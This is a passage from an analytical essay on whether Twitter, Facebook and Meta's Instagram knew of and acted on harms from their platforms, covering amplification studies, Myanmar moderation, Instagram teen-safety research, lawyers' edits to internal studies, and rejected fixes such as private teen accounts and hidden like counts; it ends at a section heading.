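Companies can detect effects that outlast an ordinary A/B test if they keep a control group for years. Twitter kept such a group when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, leaving a random 1% of its users on a timeline that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to find out whose posts the ranking favoured between April and August 2020.

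The study measured amplification by dividing the share of users with ranked timelines who saw a set of tweets by the share of users with chronological timelines who saw them, then subtracting one. If a party's tweets reached 6% of users with ranked timelines and 4% of those with chronological ones, the amplification is 50%. The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In every country except Germany, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than that of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Contrary to a common belief, the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate parties.

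For individual politicians, there was no link between party and amplification. This differs from the result for whole parties because a party's reach counts each person once. Imagine two politicians who each reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline and 150 on the ranked one. If the 50 extra people are the same for both, their party's reach grows from 100 to 150. If they are different people, it grows to 200, though each politician's amplification is 50% in both cases.

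Twitter could not say why its ranking favoured the right. Rumman Chowdhury, one of its research leaders, wrote that the "why" was a much harder question than the "what", as Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the 'political right'* reported. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content* quoted her as saying the cause could be an unintended bias in the model, the way people tweet, or both. New York University researchers offered a guess in The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021). Conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning that their posts drew an unusual number of replies, many hostile, and replies raise a post's score whatever their tone.

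Twitter had therefore been recording the data since 2016, but did not publish this measurement until October 2021. Even then, nobody at Twitter had shown that the effect was a harm, and it may not be one. Chowdhury argued that amplification is a problem only if it comes from how the company built the algorithm rather than from how people use it, and on that view nobody could judge the result without knowing its cause. The case is evidence of how long a company can hold data on a large effect before anyone calculates it, but it should not be counted as a harm that Twitter let continue.

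Measuring how much a platform amplifies an account can't show what the company intended. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an outside audit of Twitter, found that the ranking amplified Elon Musk's account far more than any other. The newsletter Platformer had alleged that Twitter added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. The audit's results are consistent with the allegation but don't prove that the code existed.

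Facebook's engineers noticed a harm almost at once in October 2021 because the company had the metric they needed. Posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation were getting up to 30% more views, although the feed was supposed to show them to fewer people. According to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), the engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault also stopped the feed from demoting probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, and exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to possible risks of this kind. Meta confirmed the fault but said its effects were "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" that occurred on five occasions.

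Someone had introduced the fault in 2019, but it did no noticeable damage for two years, and once it did, Facebook's monitoring caught it within days or weeks. The five months that followed show a failure of ability, because the engineers knew about the harm and were looking for a fix. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) therefore goes too far in treating the episode as a sign that Facebook had lost control of its own creation. The case supports the argument for awareness mainly by contrast. Facebook had decided years earlier that views of misinformation were worth counting, and without that count it might have taken years to notice the problem.

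### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious case is Myanmar, where Facebook grew quickly in a language that almost none of its staff could read. In 2012, only 1.1% of the population used the internet. The government opened up the phone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Violence between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had killed scores of people in 2012, and calls for more violence soon appeared on Facebook. A military campaign later drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. In March 2018, a United Nations investigator said that Facebook had been used to incite hatred and violence against them.

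Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reconstructed what Facebook could see of posts in Myanmar. In 2014 the company had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. In 2015 it had about four, for 7.3 million active users in the country. English-speaking reviewers in Manila handled other posts, and one of them recalled telling the client, "I don't know the language." The form for reporting a post was also in English. Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese call to kill every Muslim in the country into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, but one of its officials conceded that its systems had trouble with Burmese script. As Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy* explains, people in Myanmar type in two font systems, one of which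 allows several ways of writing the same word.

Encryption posed a different obstacle. Facebook commissioned *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. The assessment warned that people spreading hate might move to WhatsApp, Facebook's encrypted messaging service, where the company would have much less power to act.

People outside Facebook repeatedly warned it about harms it could not see for itself. BSR dates the first warnings from civil society groups to 2012. The filmmaker Aela Callan told Reuters that she met Elliott Schrage, a Facebook vice-president, in November 2013 to alert him, but that he did not connect her with anyone "who could deal with the actual problem". In 2014 a researcher, Matt Schissler, sent Facebook specific examples, including a page whose title promised to commit genocide against Muslims. That page came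 down. Schissler spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015, and the entrepreneur David Madden gave a similar talk two months later, attended by Mia Garlick, the Asia Pacific policy chief. Garlick later admitted to Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond".

Someone who could have hired more reviewers had very likely heard about the problem by early 2015, when a second Burmese speaker started work. If the harm began in mid-2012, awareness was missing for at most about two and a half years. Hiring people who could read the posts would have partly fixed the problem, but Facebook did little of this for the next three years. Awareness therefore failed first in Myanmar, but the failure of willingness lasted longer. By June 2018 the outsourced operation had about 60 reviewers for Myanmar. At the $850 to $1,000 a month that Reuters reported, their wages would come to at most $720,000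 a year, or about 0.005% of Facebook's 2017 net income of $15.9 billion.

This verdict covers reviewing and removing posts. Nobody seems to have established whether the feed's ranking also spread the hatred. BSR concluded that Facebook had not caused or contributed to the security risks and was only "directly linked" to them through its users' posts. Yet BSR also advised Facebook to research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, which suggests that the question was still open. Facebook paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control, and Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the result "anodyne". Even so, Warofka (2018), writing for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, admitted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" and agreed that the company could and should do more.

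Outsiders still can't tell how far ranking algorithms amplify hatred. Human Rights Myanmar hoped to measure this for *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), but gave up after months of monitoring because the platforms released too little information. The group did follow 232 hateful Facebook posts that it found between August 2025 and July 2026. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, an improvement on 2015, but over a third of the original posts were still up after a month.

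### Sophie Zhang and the choice of where to look

Critics can reply that a company's hiring choices determine what it knows. If Facebook could read Burmese posts only after it chose to pay people who could read Burmese, its ignorance resulted from a budget decision, and much of what looks like a failure of awareness was a lack of willingness.

Sophie Zhang's disclosures are the best evidence for this view. Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook who worked on fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares from accounts that aren't what they seem. She found that governments and parties were using it to make leaders look popular or to harass their opponents. When Facebook dismissed her in 2020, she left a long memo, which BuzzFeed News reported, and in 2021 she took her evidence to the Guardian. By her account, Facebook took nearly a year to remove a network boosting the president of Honduras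 after she reported it in 2018, and fourteen months to act against one that harassed the opposition in Azerbaijan. The Guardian found that Facebook moved much faster when the country was the United States, South Korea, Taiwan or Poland. Facebook replied that it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities and had taken down more than 100 such networks.

Zhang's claims are allegations, but they are detailed and documented. Nobody with authority at Facebook seems to have known about the Honduran network before she found it, largely on her own initiative, which points to a failure of awareness. The months of delay after she told her managers point to a failure of willingness, unless Facebook lacked the means to act. Its quick removals in richer countries suggest that it had them.

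Limited resources can leave unintended gaps. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a BSR review which found that Meta's tools flagged a much larger share of possible violations in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR thought the likely reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Hebrew is the main language of a rich country, so a simple wish to save money on poor markets can't explain why someone saw a need for the software in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

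No company can investigate everything, and not every gap is strategic ignorance. Microsoft apparently did not suspect the attack that ruined Tay. Facebook's managers, however, had heard warnings about Myanmar for years, and they had Zhang's reports on Honduras and Azerbaijan. If the people who set the budget have been warned about a harm and decide not to fund an investigation, that is a failure of willingness, even if the company still has no metric for the harm.

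## What counts as knowing: Instagram's internal research

Facebook missed much of the hatred in Myanmar because it employed almost nobody who could read it. But for Instagram, which Meta also owns, the company employed researchers with doctorates in psychology, economics and public health, gave them usage logs, and received years of reports on how its apps made people feel. The dispute is over whether those reports amounted to knowledge. Many were surveys, and Meta maintains that such research doesn't prove its apps harmed anyone.

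Proof is too strict a test of awareness, since companies rarely have it. A company can know enough to investigate a feature long before it knows enough to redesign the product. Suppose managers think there is a one-in-five chance that a feature is making 100,000 teenagers depressed. The feature is probably harmless, but the expected number of teenagers it makes depressed is 20,000. That easily justifies a study, but it may not justify removing a feature that millions of people like.

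By a fairer test, a company understands a harm once qualified staff conclude that it is probably happening, based on the kind of evidence the company uses for its other decisions. Bad news then has to meet the same standard as good news. Facebook already trusts what users report about themselves when it uses survey answers to rank its feed. A large survey often meets the standard, unlike a gloomy remark in a staff chat.

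### What Meta's researchers measured

Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch of New York University's Stern School of Business have gathered much of what outsiders know about this research. In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* (January 2026), they announced a website that catalogues 31 studies Meta carried out between 2018 and 2024. They sort the studies into seven groups: three of testimony, and one each of correlational studies, studies that followed people over time, experiments, and Meta staff's reviews of academic work.

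Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that leaks and court filings are their only sources. They also support a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, so they are not neutral. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to release studies that found Instagram harmless, so outsiders can't tell how many such studies Meta has. This selective release is a serious problem for anyone asking whether Instagram harms teenagers on balance. It matters less for awareness, because a manager can learn about a harm from one sound study, unless other studies gave the manager good reason to disbelieve it.

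Many of the details come from *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts suing Meta and other companies. The districts' lawyers chose the quotations, so most of the findings below are allegations backed by documents. The last row comes from disclosures by Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta.

| Year | Whom Meta surveyed | Result | Highest level of awareness shown |
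|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,300 Facebook users | An intern's model counted nearly 200,000 people "we could call addicted" | Measured |
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users | 3.1% had severe "problematic use", 55% mild | Known to Mark Zuckerberg |
| 2019 | 42,000 Facebook users in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use | Understood |
| 2019 | 30,000 Instagram users, in May and again in October | Teenagers had more bad experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas | Understood |
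| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five felt that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves | Understood |
| 2021 | 237,923 Instagram users | 51.6% had had a bad experience in the past seven days | Known to Meta's chief product officer |

The intern emailed Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed and now runs Instagram, and asked to discuss the findings. Mosseri didn't meet him, and later testified that he can't meet every intern who gets in touch. That is a reasonable rule, but it meant the intern didn't get to discuss the findings in person with someone who could have acted on them.

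Staff did email the next year's survey results to Zuckerberg and share them with Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer. When lawyers later asked Zuckerberg about the 3.1%, he agreed that 3% of billions is "a lot of people". Awareness of compulsive Facebook use therefore reached the fourth level in 2018.

Estimates of how common problematic use was depended on the questions the researchers asked. In 2019 they revised the questions and counted people as having problematic use only if, "very often" or "all the time", they both felt guilty or out of control and found that their use damaged their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. 12.5% met this definition. Another 11% reported frequent damage but lost control only sometimes, so a slightly looser definition would have nearly doubled the figure. Even the lowest estimate meant millions of people, though an executive could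 fairly ask which one to believe.

The 2021 Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey asked Instagram users what had happened to them in the past week. With almost 238,000 respondents, chance alone would typically move the 51.6% figure by only about 0.1 percentage points. The larger uncertainty comes from who chose to answer and what they counted as a bad experience, which could be anything from an irritating post to a threat. The questions about specific experiences are more informative. According to Béjar, about 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances within seven days, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts.

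Meta's public reports made such problems look far rarer because they give the prevalence of rule-breaking content, which is its share of everything people view. As an invented example, suppose 0.05% of views are of bullying posts and each teenager sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. If bullying posts reach everyone equally, the chance that a teenager sees at least one in a week is 1 − 0.9995¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 50%. A survey could then find that half of teenagers had seen bullying in the past week, even though only one view in 2,000 was of a bullying post. Surveys also pick up cruelty that breaks no rule. An executive who read only the prevalence figures could sincerely have thought the problem was tiny.

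Béjar described this gap in an email to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. According to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, he wrote that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates". He also wrote to Zuckerberg and Mosseri in October 2021. Meta tried to keep him from testifying at a 2026 trial because he had deleted Signal messages, but the judge denied the motion, calling it a "Hail Mary". His credibility matters little on this point because the survey was Meta's own and the email shows who received the warning.

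### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that could show whether an app makes people unhappy or whether unhappy people use it more, which surveys alone can't show. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. The research firm Nielsen would help, and Meta would combine surveys with its own logs and data from participants' phones.

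Meta began with a pilot in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less, according to September 2020 slides quoted in *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. The brief doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. Meta then halted the project. Internally, it blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company, meaning that participants had read that Facebook was bad for them and so expected to feel better without it. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported that a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, later told reporters the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed.

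The objection that participants' expectations could have influenced the results is valid, because researchers can't give anyone a placebo Facebook and participants always know which group they are in. But Meta's researchers must have known that when they described their design as "of much higher quality" than outside studies. They could also have tested for the problem by asking participants beforehand what they expected and checking whether those who expected to feel better improved more. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked whether press coverage could really account for the whole effect. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results quiet and they leaked, the company would look like a tobacco company.

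A larger experiment suggests that the pilot was right about the direction of the effect. Before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta paid people to deactivate their accounts. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. Both average improvements are small, and Facebook may be unusually unpleasant to use before an election.

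Mercury shows that Meta had measured a likely harm and that some of its researchers understood it as one. It doesn't clearly establish the fourth level, because Clegg ran policy and communications and had no direct control of the product. Meta admits that it ended the study and disputes only the motive. The coding rule counts the months that followed as a failure of willingness if executives wanted to avoid a bad result, and as a failure of awareness if they honestly thought the data worthless. The strongest evidence against Meta's explanation is that it called off further work when it could have repaired the study's design.

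Three months after the slides, Meta answered a written question from the US Senate about whether Facebook could determine if heavier use was correlated with signs of depression among teenage girls. Meta answered "No", which the school districts call a lie. Mercury doesn't prove that Meta lied, since the pilot tested the effect of quitting Facebook and the quoted results don't mention teenage girls. But Meta had logs of how long girls used its apps and had surveyed thousands of teenagers about their feelings, which is enough to calculate a correlation. A claim that it hadn't tried would therefore have been more believable than a claim that it couldn't.

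### Meta's other objections

Meta complains of "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and it is partly right. The most memorable line in the school districts' brief is one researcher's opinion, given in a chat, that Instagram is "a drug" and its staff are "basically pushers".

Percentages can also mislead when quoted without context. According to a much-quoted slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied in 2021 that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. If half of all teenage girls have them, Instagram would still make them worse for one in six girls overall.

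Meta also objected that its critics ignored the benefits. For 11 of the 12 problems in the same research, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. This should matter a great deal to parents deciding whether to allow an account. But helping some girls doesn't undo the harm to others, and a company can know about both.

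Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2024 that "there's a difference between correlation and causation", which is a fair objection to most of Meta's surveys on mood. It doesn't apply to an experiment like Mercury. It also doesn't apply when a fourteen-year-old reports that a stranger sent her a sexual message last week, because the message itself is the harm and its source can be identified without a statistical model.

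Meta's defence of the research did not persuade the people who had done it. When the company published annotated versions of the leaked slides in 2021, a researcher who had worked on the two surveys of 30,000 Instagram users protested that Meta was "throwing us under the bus". A colleague accepted that Meta had to dispute the causal claims in public, but asked why it was so hard, internally, to take responsibility for bad experiences the company could do more to limit. Their complaints are good evidence of the third level of awareness, because they show that Meta's qualified staff thought the harm was real while the company was playing down their work.

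### The dispute over teenagers

Meta's executives could reasonably have doubted their own staff if outside experts thought Instagram was probably harmless, but experts disagree about whether it is. The *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*, from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, cites researchers at Oxford, the University of California, Irvine, the UK Medical Research Council and Stanford who found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) describes a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents in which digital technology explained just 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did.

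In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the harm is large enough to affect whole populations. They think studies like the potato study dilute the effect by mixing social media with all other screen use, girls with boys, and depression with every other measure of well-being. That is plausible, although a researcher who tries enough subgroups will eventually find a large effect in one of them by chance. Haidt and Rausch also rely on trials in which people cut their use for a sustained period. In a 2025 review by Burnell and colleagues, the average improvement in such trials was about 0.22 standard deviations.

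The two sides' numbers, 0.4% of the variation in well-being and an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations, are closer than they sound. In a trial with two equal groups, an improvement of that size explains about 1.2% of the variation. Effects this small can still change how many teenagers need help. Suppose 10% score high enough on a depression scale to need it, and scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score improved by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would fall to 6.7%. If scores improved by 0.06 standard deviations, as in the Facebook deactivation experiment, it would fall to 9%. Across tens of millions of teenagers, even the smaller change would be worth having, if the effect is real and lasts.

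Much of the quarrel comes from people answering different questions. Haidt and Rausch separate the question of whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s from the question of whether the product is safe today. Platformer makes a similar distinction and argues that the two camps have been talking past each other. The distinction matters for Meta's awareness because an informed executive with the BEEF results in 2021 could honestly doubt that Instagram was driving up depression across a whole generation, but not that many young teenagers had been sexually approached on Instagram that week.

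Meta held research that favoured it to a lower standard. Around the 2020 election, academics working with the company changed what consenting users saw for three months. One experiment showed some users their posts newest first. On Facebook, another removed reshared posts and a third reduced posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had much effect on political attitudes. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, concluded that some proposed remedies might be less promising than people had hoped. Clegg went further, writing that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* called this reading misleading.

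Clegg's conclusion went further than the evidence supports, because these experiments, like ordinary A/B tests, would miss a harm that builds up over years or spreads between people. The studies give Meta a decent reason to doubt that its ranking polarises voters, so it would be unfair to call the company aware of a harm on that issue. But Meta treated a bad result from a limited pilot as worthless, when that result was at least some evidence of danger if null results from limited experiments are good evidence of safety.

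### What reached the executives

Witnesses disagree about who at Meta could have acted on all this. Béjar, who worked there from 2009 to 2015 and as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, was the first witness when 29 states took the company to trial in Oakland in August 2026. He thought only Zuckerberg could have changed things. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he testified, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reported that he blamed the culture Zuckerberg had created for making safety features "practically impossible" to deliver.

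Zuckerberg wasn't the only person who could change Instagram, so it makes more sense to treat Cox and Mosseri as people with authority over the app too. On Béjar's view, awareness was complete only when Zuckerberg knew, which means Meta could count as unaware of something its own product chief knew. Staff testified that a meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. Meta also probably wouldn't have tested hiding like counts, in its earlier Project Daisy, unless someone senior had heard about social comparison.

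Meta's lawyers stood between the researchers and these executives. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams examined four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, two of them relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were at their stage of development. A third described efforts to block or redesign research on mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives on the harmful content that teenagers see. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

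American courts normally keep a lawyer's advice confidential, but not when the client uses it to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams applied that exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. In a footnote she limited her finding to probable cause, or reasonable grounds for belief, and left open whether Meta had done anything wrong. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported Meta's reply that these were routine discussions and that it had deleted no findings. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. In July the District's Court of Appeals let her order stand without endorsing it, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Meta had asked for an exceptional remedy, which the court would grant only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled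 out her conclusion.

Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and sided with Meta. Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge, found that the company had destroyed nothing. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) summarises the reasoning from an order dated June 2026. Three of the documents concerned MYST, a study that followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. Meta had produced seven versions of it and kept the drafts from before the lawyers' advice, so anyone could compare them to see what had changed. Kang ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions but kept the legal advice confidential. He did the same with a disputed slide deck in another order, unsealed in June, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026).

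Two business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supported Meta's appeal in Washington. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), they pointed out that lawyers routinely check drafts for careless wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. They have a good argument, because a researcher who writes "this is negligence" on a slide is offering a legal opinion they aren't qualified to give.

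But a practice can be lawful and still keep a company ignorant. Keeping an early draft in Meta's archive is enough for a court, because opposing lawyers can demand it, but that doesn't help a manager who sees only the final version and doesn't know an earlier one exists. Kang's ruling therefore answers the charge that Meta destroyed evidence, but doesn't establish what its executives learned.

The MYST study, at least, went ahead. The school districts quote early results in which 37% of teenagers paid little attention to how they were using Instagram and 28% had trouble controlling their use. Whatever the lawyers did to the proposal, they didn't stop Meta from measuring this harm. Confidentiality makes it hard to learn why Meta made its research decisions. The Los Angeles judge let the plaintiffs comment on the direction of Meta's research and its failure to publish, but not look into the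 legal advice that may have motivated those decisions. Legal advice is worth protecting, but one needs to know the motive to tell whether a company failed to look for harm or refused to.

Jason Sattizahn has given the most serious account of lawyers' influence on Meta's research. He was a researcher at the company from 2018 to April 2024, working on Facebook Marketplace and other products before moving to the virtual reality headset division in 2022. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he accused Meta before a Senate subcommittee of manipulating research to cover up dangers to users, including children. MLex (2026) reported his testimony at two state trials the following year. He told the New Mexico jury that a company lawyer had been involved in "every single stage of research" and had the final word. In Tennessee he testified that Meta had asked him, during a trip to Germany,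 to delete data from surveys of families about child sexual exploitation.

The German story is still an allegation, but if true, it is worse than anything in the four documents, because it would mean that Meta erased a harm at the first level, before anyone could measure it. The story concerns virtual reality rather than Instagram, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted its relevance to the Oakland trial, which she ran, for that reason, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She also observed that Sattizahn was not a high-level employee and insisted that he stick to specific incidents. But she rejected Meta's attempt to exclude everything its lawyers had told him, because she considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice.

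Days later she used similar reasoning to let the states show the jury a staff chat from 7 July 2023 that Kang had protected. (Its date and subject match the last of the four documents in the Washington case.) According to MLex's (2026) description of the chat, Instagram's well-being team watched at least six lawyers edit slides it was preparing for Mosseri and for Max Eulenstein, the app's head of product. The lawyers cut figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times. A lawyer also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it.

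Francesco Fogu, a design director, wrote at the time that the changes could alter the outcome of the discussions. His colleague Meagan Palatino guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She also passed on an instruction from one of them: "For Max or higher, we should try to get it buttoned up".

Mosseri told the jury that he hadn't known about this and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Fogu, who still works for Meta, now plays down the edits. He testified that if the lawyers removed something from the start of the deck, the team made sure to include it later, and that the meeting led to Teen Accounts. His messages from 2023 are probably better evidence of what he thought then than his testimony three years later. But he may be right about the deck, and comparing the original with the final version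 would show whether the figures were kept.

In *Global-Tech*, Pentalpha hid a fact from its lawyer so that it could rely on his reassurance. Instagram's lawyers, if Palatino understood them correctly, hid facts from executives so that the executives could truthfully deny having seen them. No evidence shows that Mosseri asked for this, so he doesn't meet the legal test for wilful blindness. The coding rule doesn't count the episode against willingness either, because it counts a blocked report only if the people in charge blocked it, and the lawyers weren't in charge of the app. That seems too generous to a company whose lawyers had read the numbers and were acting on its behalf.

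For bad experiences among young teenagers, however, the redactions change little. Béjar had told both Cox and Mosseri about these by the end of 2021, and editing a slide deck in 2023 did not change what they already knew. Each month after 2021 in which thirteen-year-olds continued to receive sexual advances was therefore a failure of either ability or willingness.

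## Fixes rejected or weakened because of their cost

When Béjar wrote to Cox and Mosseri, Meta's staff had already proposed making teenagers' accounts private by default to reduce unwanted messages. They had also estimated how much contact from strangers this would prevent and how many users Instagram would lose. The best evidence on willingness is what a company decides about fixes it has already tested or costed. Several such decisions at Meta and one at TikTok are now public. In most of them, the company kept the parts of the fix that cost little and dropped the rest.

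### Private accounts for teenagers

Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts' brief, gives a history of private accounts that is an allegation backed by internal documents. In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a senior safety executive, emailed Mosseri, who took over Instagram that autumn. Rosen described strangers finding a girl's account and messaging her, which was where "all the bad stuff happens". About a year later, Instagram's researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles. Almost all of them thought that younger users should start with private accounts, and the lead researcher recommended it. Meta then asked its growth team, which works on gaining and keeping users, how much the change would reduce growth.

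The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default. The change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages, which is nearly 2 billion a year, or about 1,300 for each teenager lost. In April 2020 the researchers learned that Instagram would not create the new default. Meta reconsidered in August, when the growth team predicted that 2.2% fewer teenagers would be using its apps each day after five years. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching immediately. Only the growth team opposed the change, and Meta didn't launch it.

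The 5.4 million figure was an estimate of unwanted interactions between adults and children, but the brief later refers to billions of "inappropriate" ones. One 14-year-old in the Los Angeles interviews described automated accounts that promised a $500 gift card, and such a message presumably counts the same as a sexual one.

After the earlier refusal, Instagram launched a weaker version in 2021. New users who gave an age under 16 saw a screen offering a public or private account, with private already selected. Teenagers who already had accounts kept their old settings. Instagram also promised to stop adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them, but its software wasn't able to do this reliably. In February 2022 staff discovered that many adults could still send such messages, partly because the software didn't block senders whose age it couldn't predict.

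One employee complained that the 2021 version had "a terrible impact on teen engagement" and did not detectably improve the company's measures of safety. This counts in Meta's favor, because the fix, at least in its weak form, seems to have prevented little harm, and Meta did accept some loss of teenage use that year. But the same employee thought the aim was to look good to regulators, who might otherwise block a planned Instagram for children under 13.

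Instagram extended private accounts to all teenagers in late 2024, as part of Teen Accounts. TikTok had done this for users under 16 in January 2021, so the change was clearly feasible. Meta now presents Teen Accounts as an example of moving "in lockstep with parents", and reports that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions. These users need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure is poor evidence that they like them. It also doesn't show whether the growth team was wrong about how many teenagers would use Instagram less.

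Under the coding rule, the failures of awareness and willingness are closer in length here than the documents might suggest. Instagram introduced direct messages in December 2013. If strangers misused them from the start and Rosen's email was the first warning to someone in charge, awareness was missing for 56 months. For teenagers with existing accounts, willingness was then missing for most of the 73 months to September 2024, excluding the time Meta spent studying the fix. That makes awareness the first failure and willingness the longest. For new users under 16, who got the default in 2021, awareness would be both the first and the longest failure.

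No jury has ruled on this history in the case that produced the brief. In early 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the first school district's claims go to trial, Lieff Cabraser (2026) announced. Her ruling means only that a jury could reasonably have sided with the district. Meta settled with that district in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026).

### Hidden like counts

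Project Daisy, which Instagram tested in the same period, hid the number of likes on people's posts. Researchers thought visible counts encouraged users to compare themselves with others and feel worse. In a test with about 3,000 users in each condition, hiding the counts reduced negative comparison by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one user in ten moving down by one point. The improvement was small but probably real, since chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.026 points (√(2/3,000)) if individual answers had a standard deviation of 1 point.

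According to Lieff Cabraser's brief, Daisy reduced time spent by 0.29% and advertising revenue by 1%. The 1% loss would have been about $840 million in 2020 if it applied to the whole company, and much less if it applied only to Instagram. Zuckerberg saw "something nice about not quantifying" likes but doubted that a complete rollout would be positive. Meta shelved Daisy in 2020, then released it in 2021 as a setting that users had to find and switch on, which only 0.72% did. If those users benefited as much as the people in the test, the average improvement across all users was 0.0007 points instead of 0.10.

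Instagram explained publicly in 2021 that hiding likes had helped some people and annoyed others, who used the counts to see what was popular. That may well be true, and the annoyance is a drawback for users that the revenue figure doesn't include. Internally, though, staff described the results as "pretty negative to FB metrics". One employee doubted that Meta could make any broad change for the sake of well-being if it couldn't make this one, which was supported by research and had been publicly announced.

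### A feed that rewarded argument

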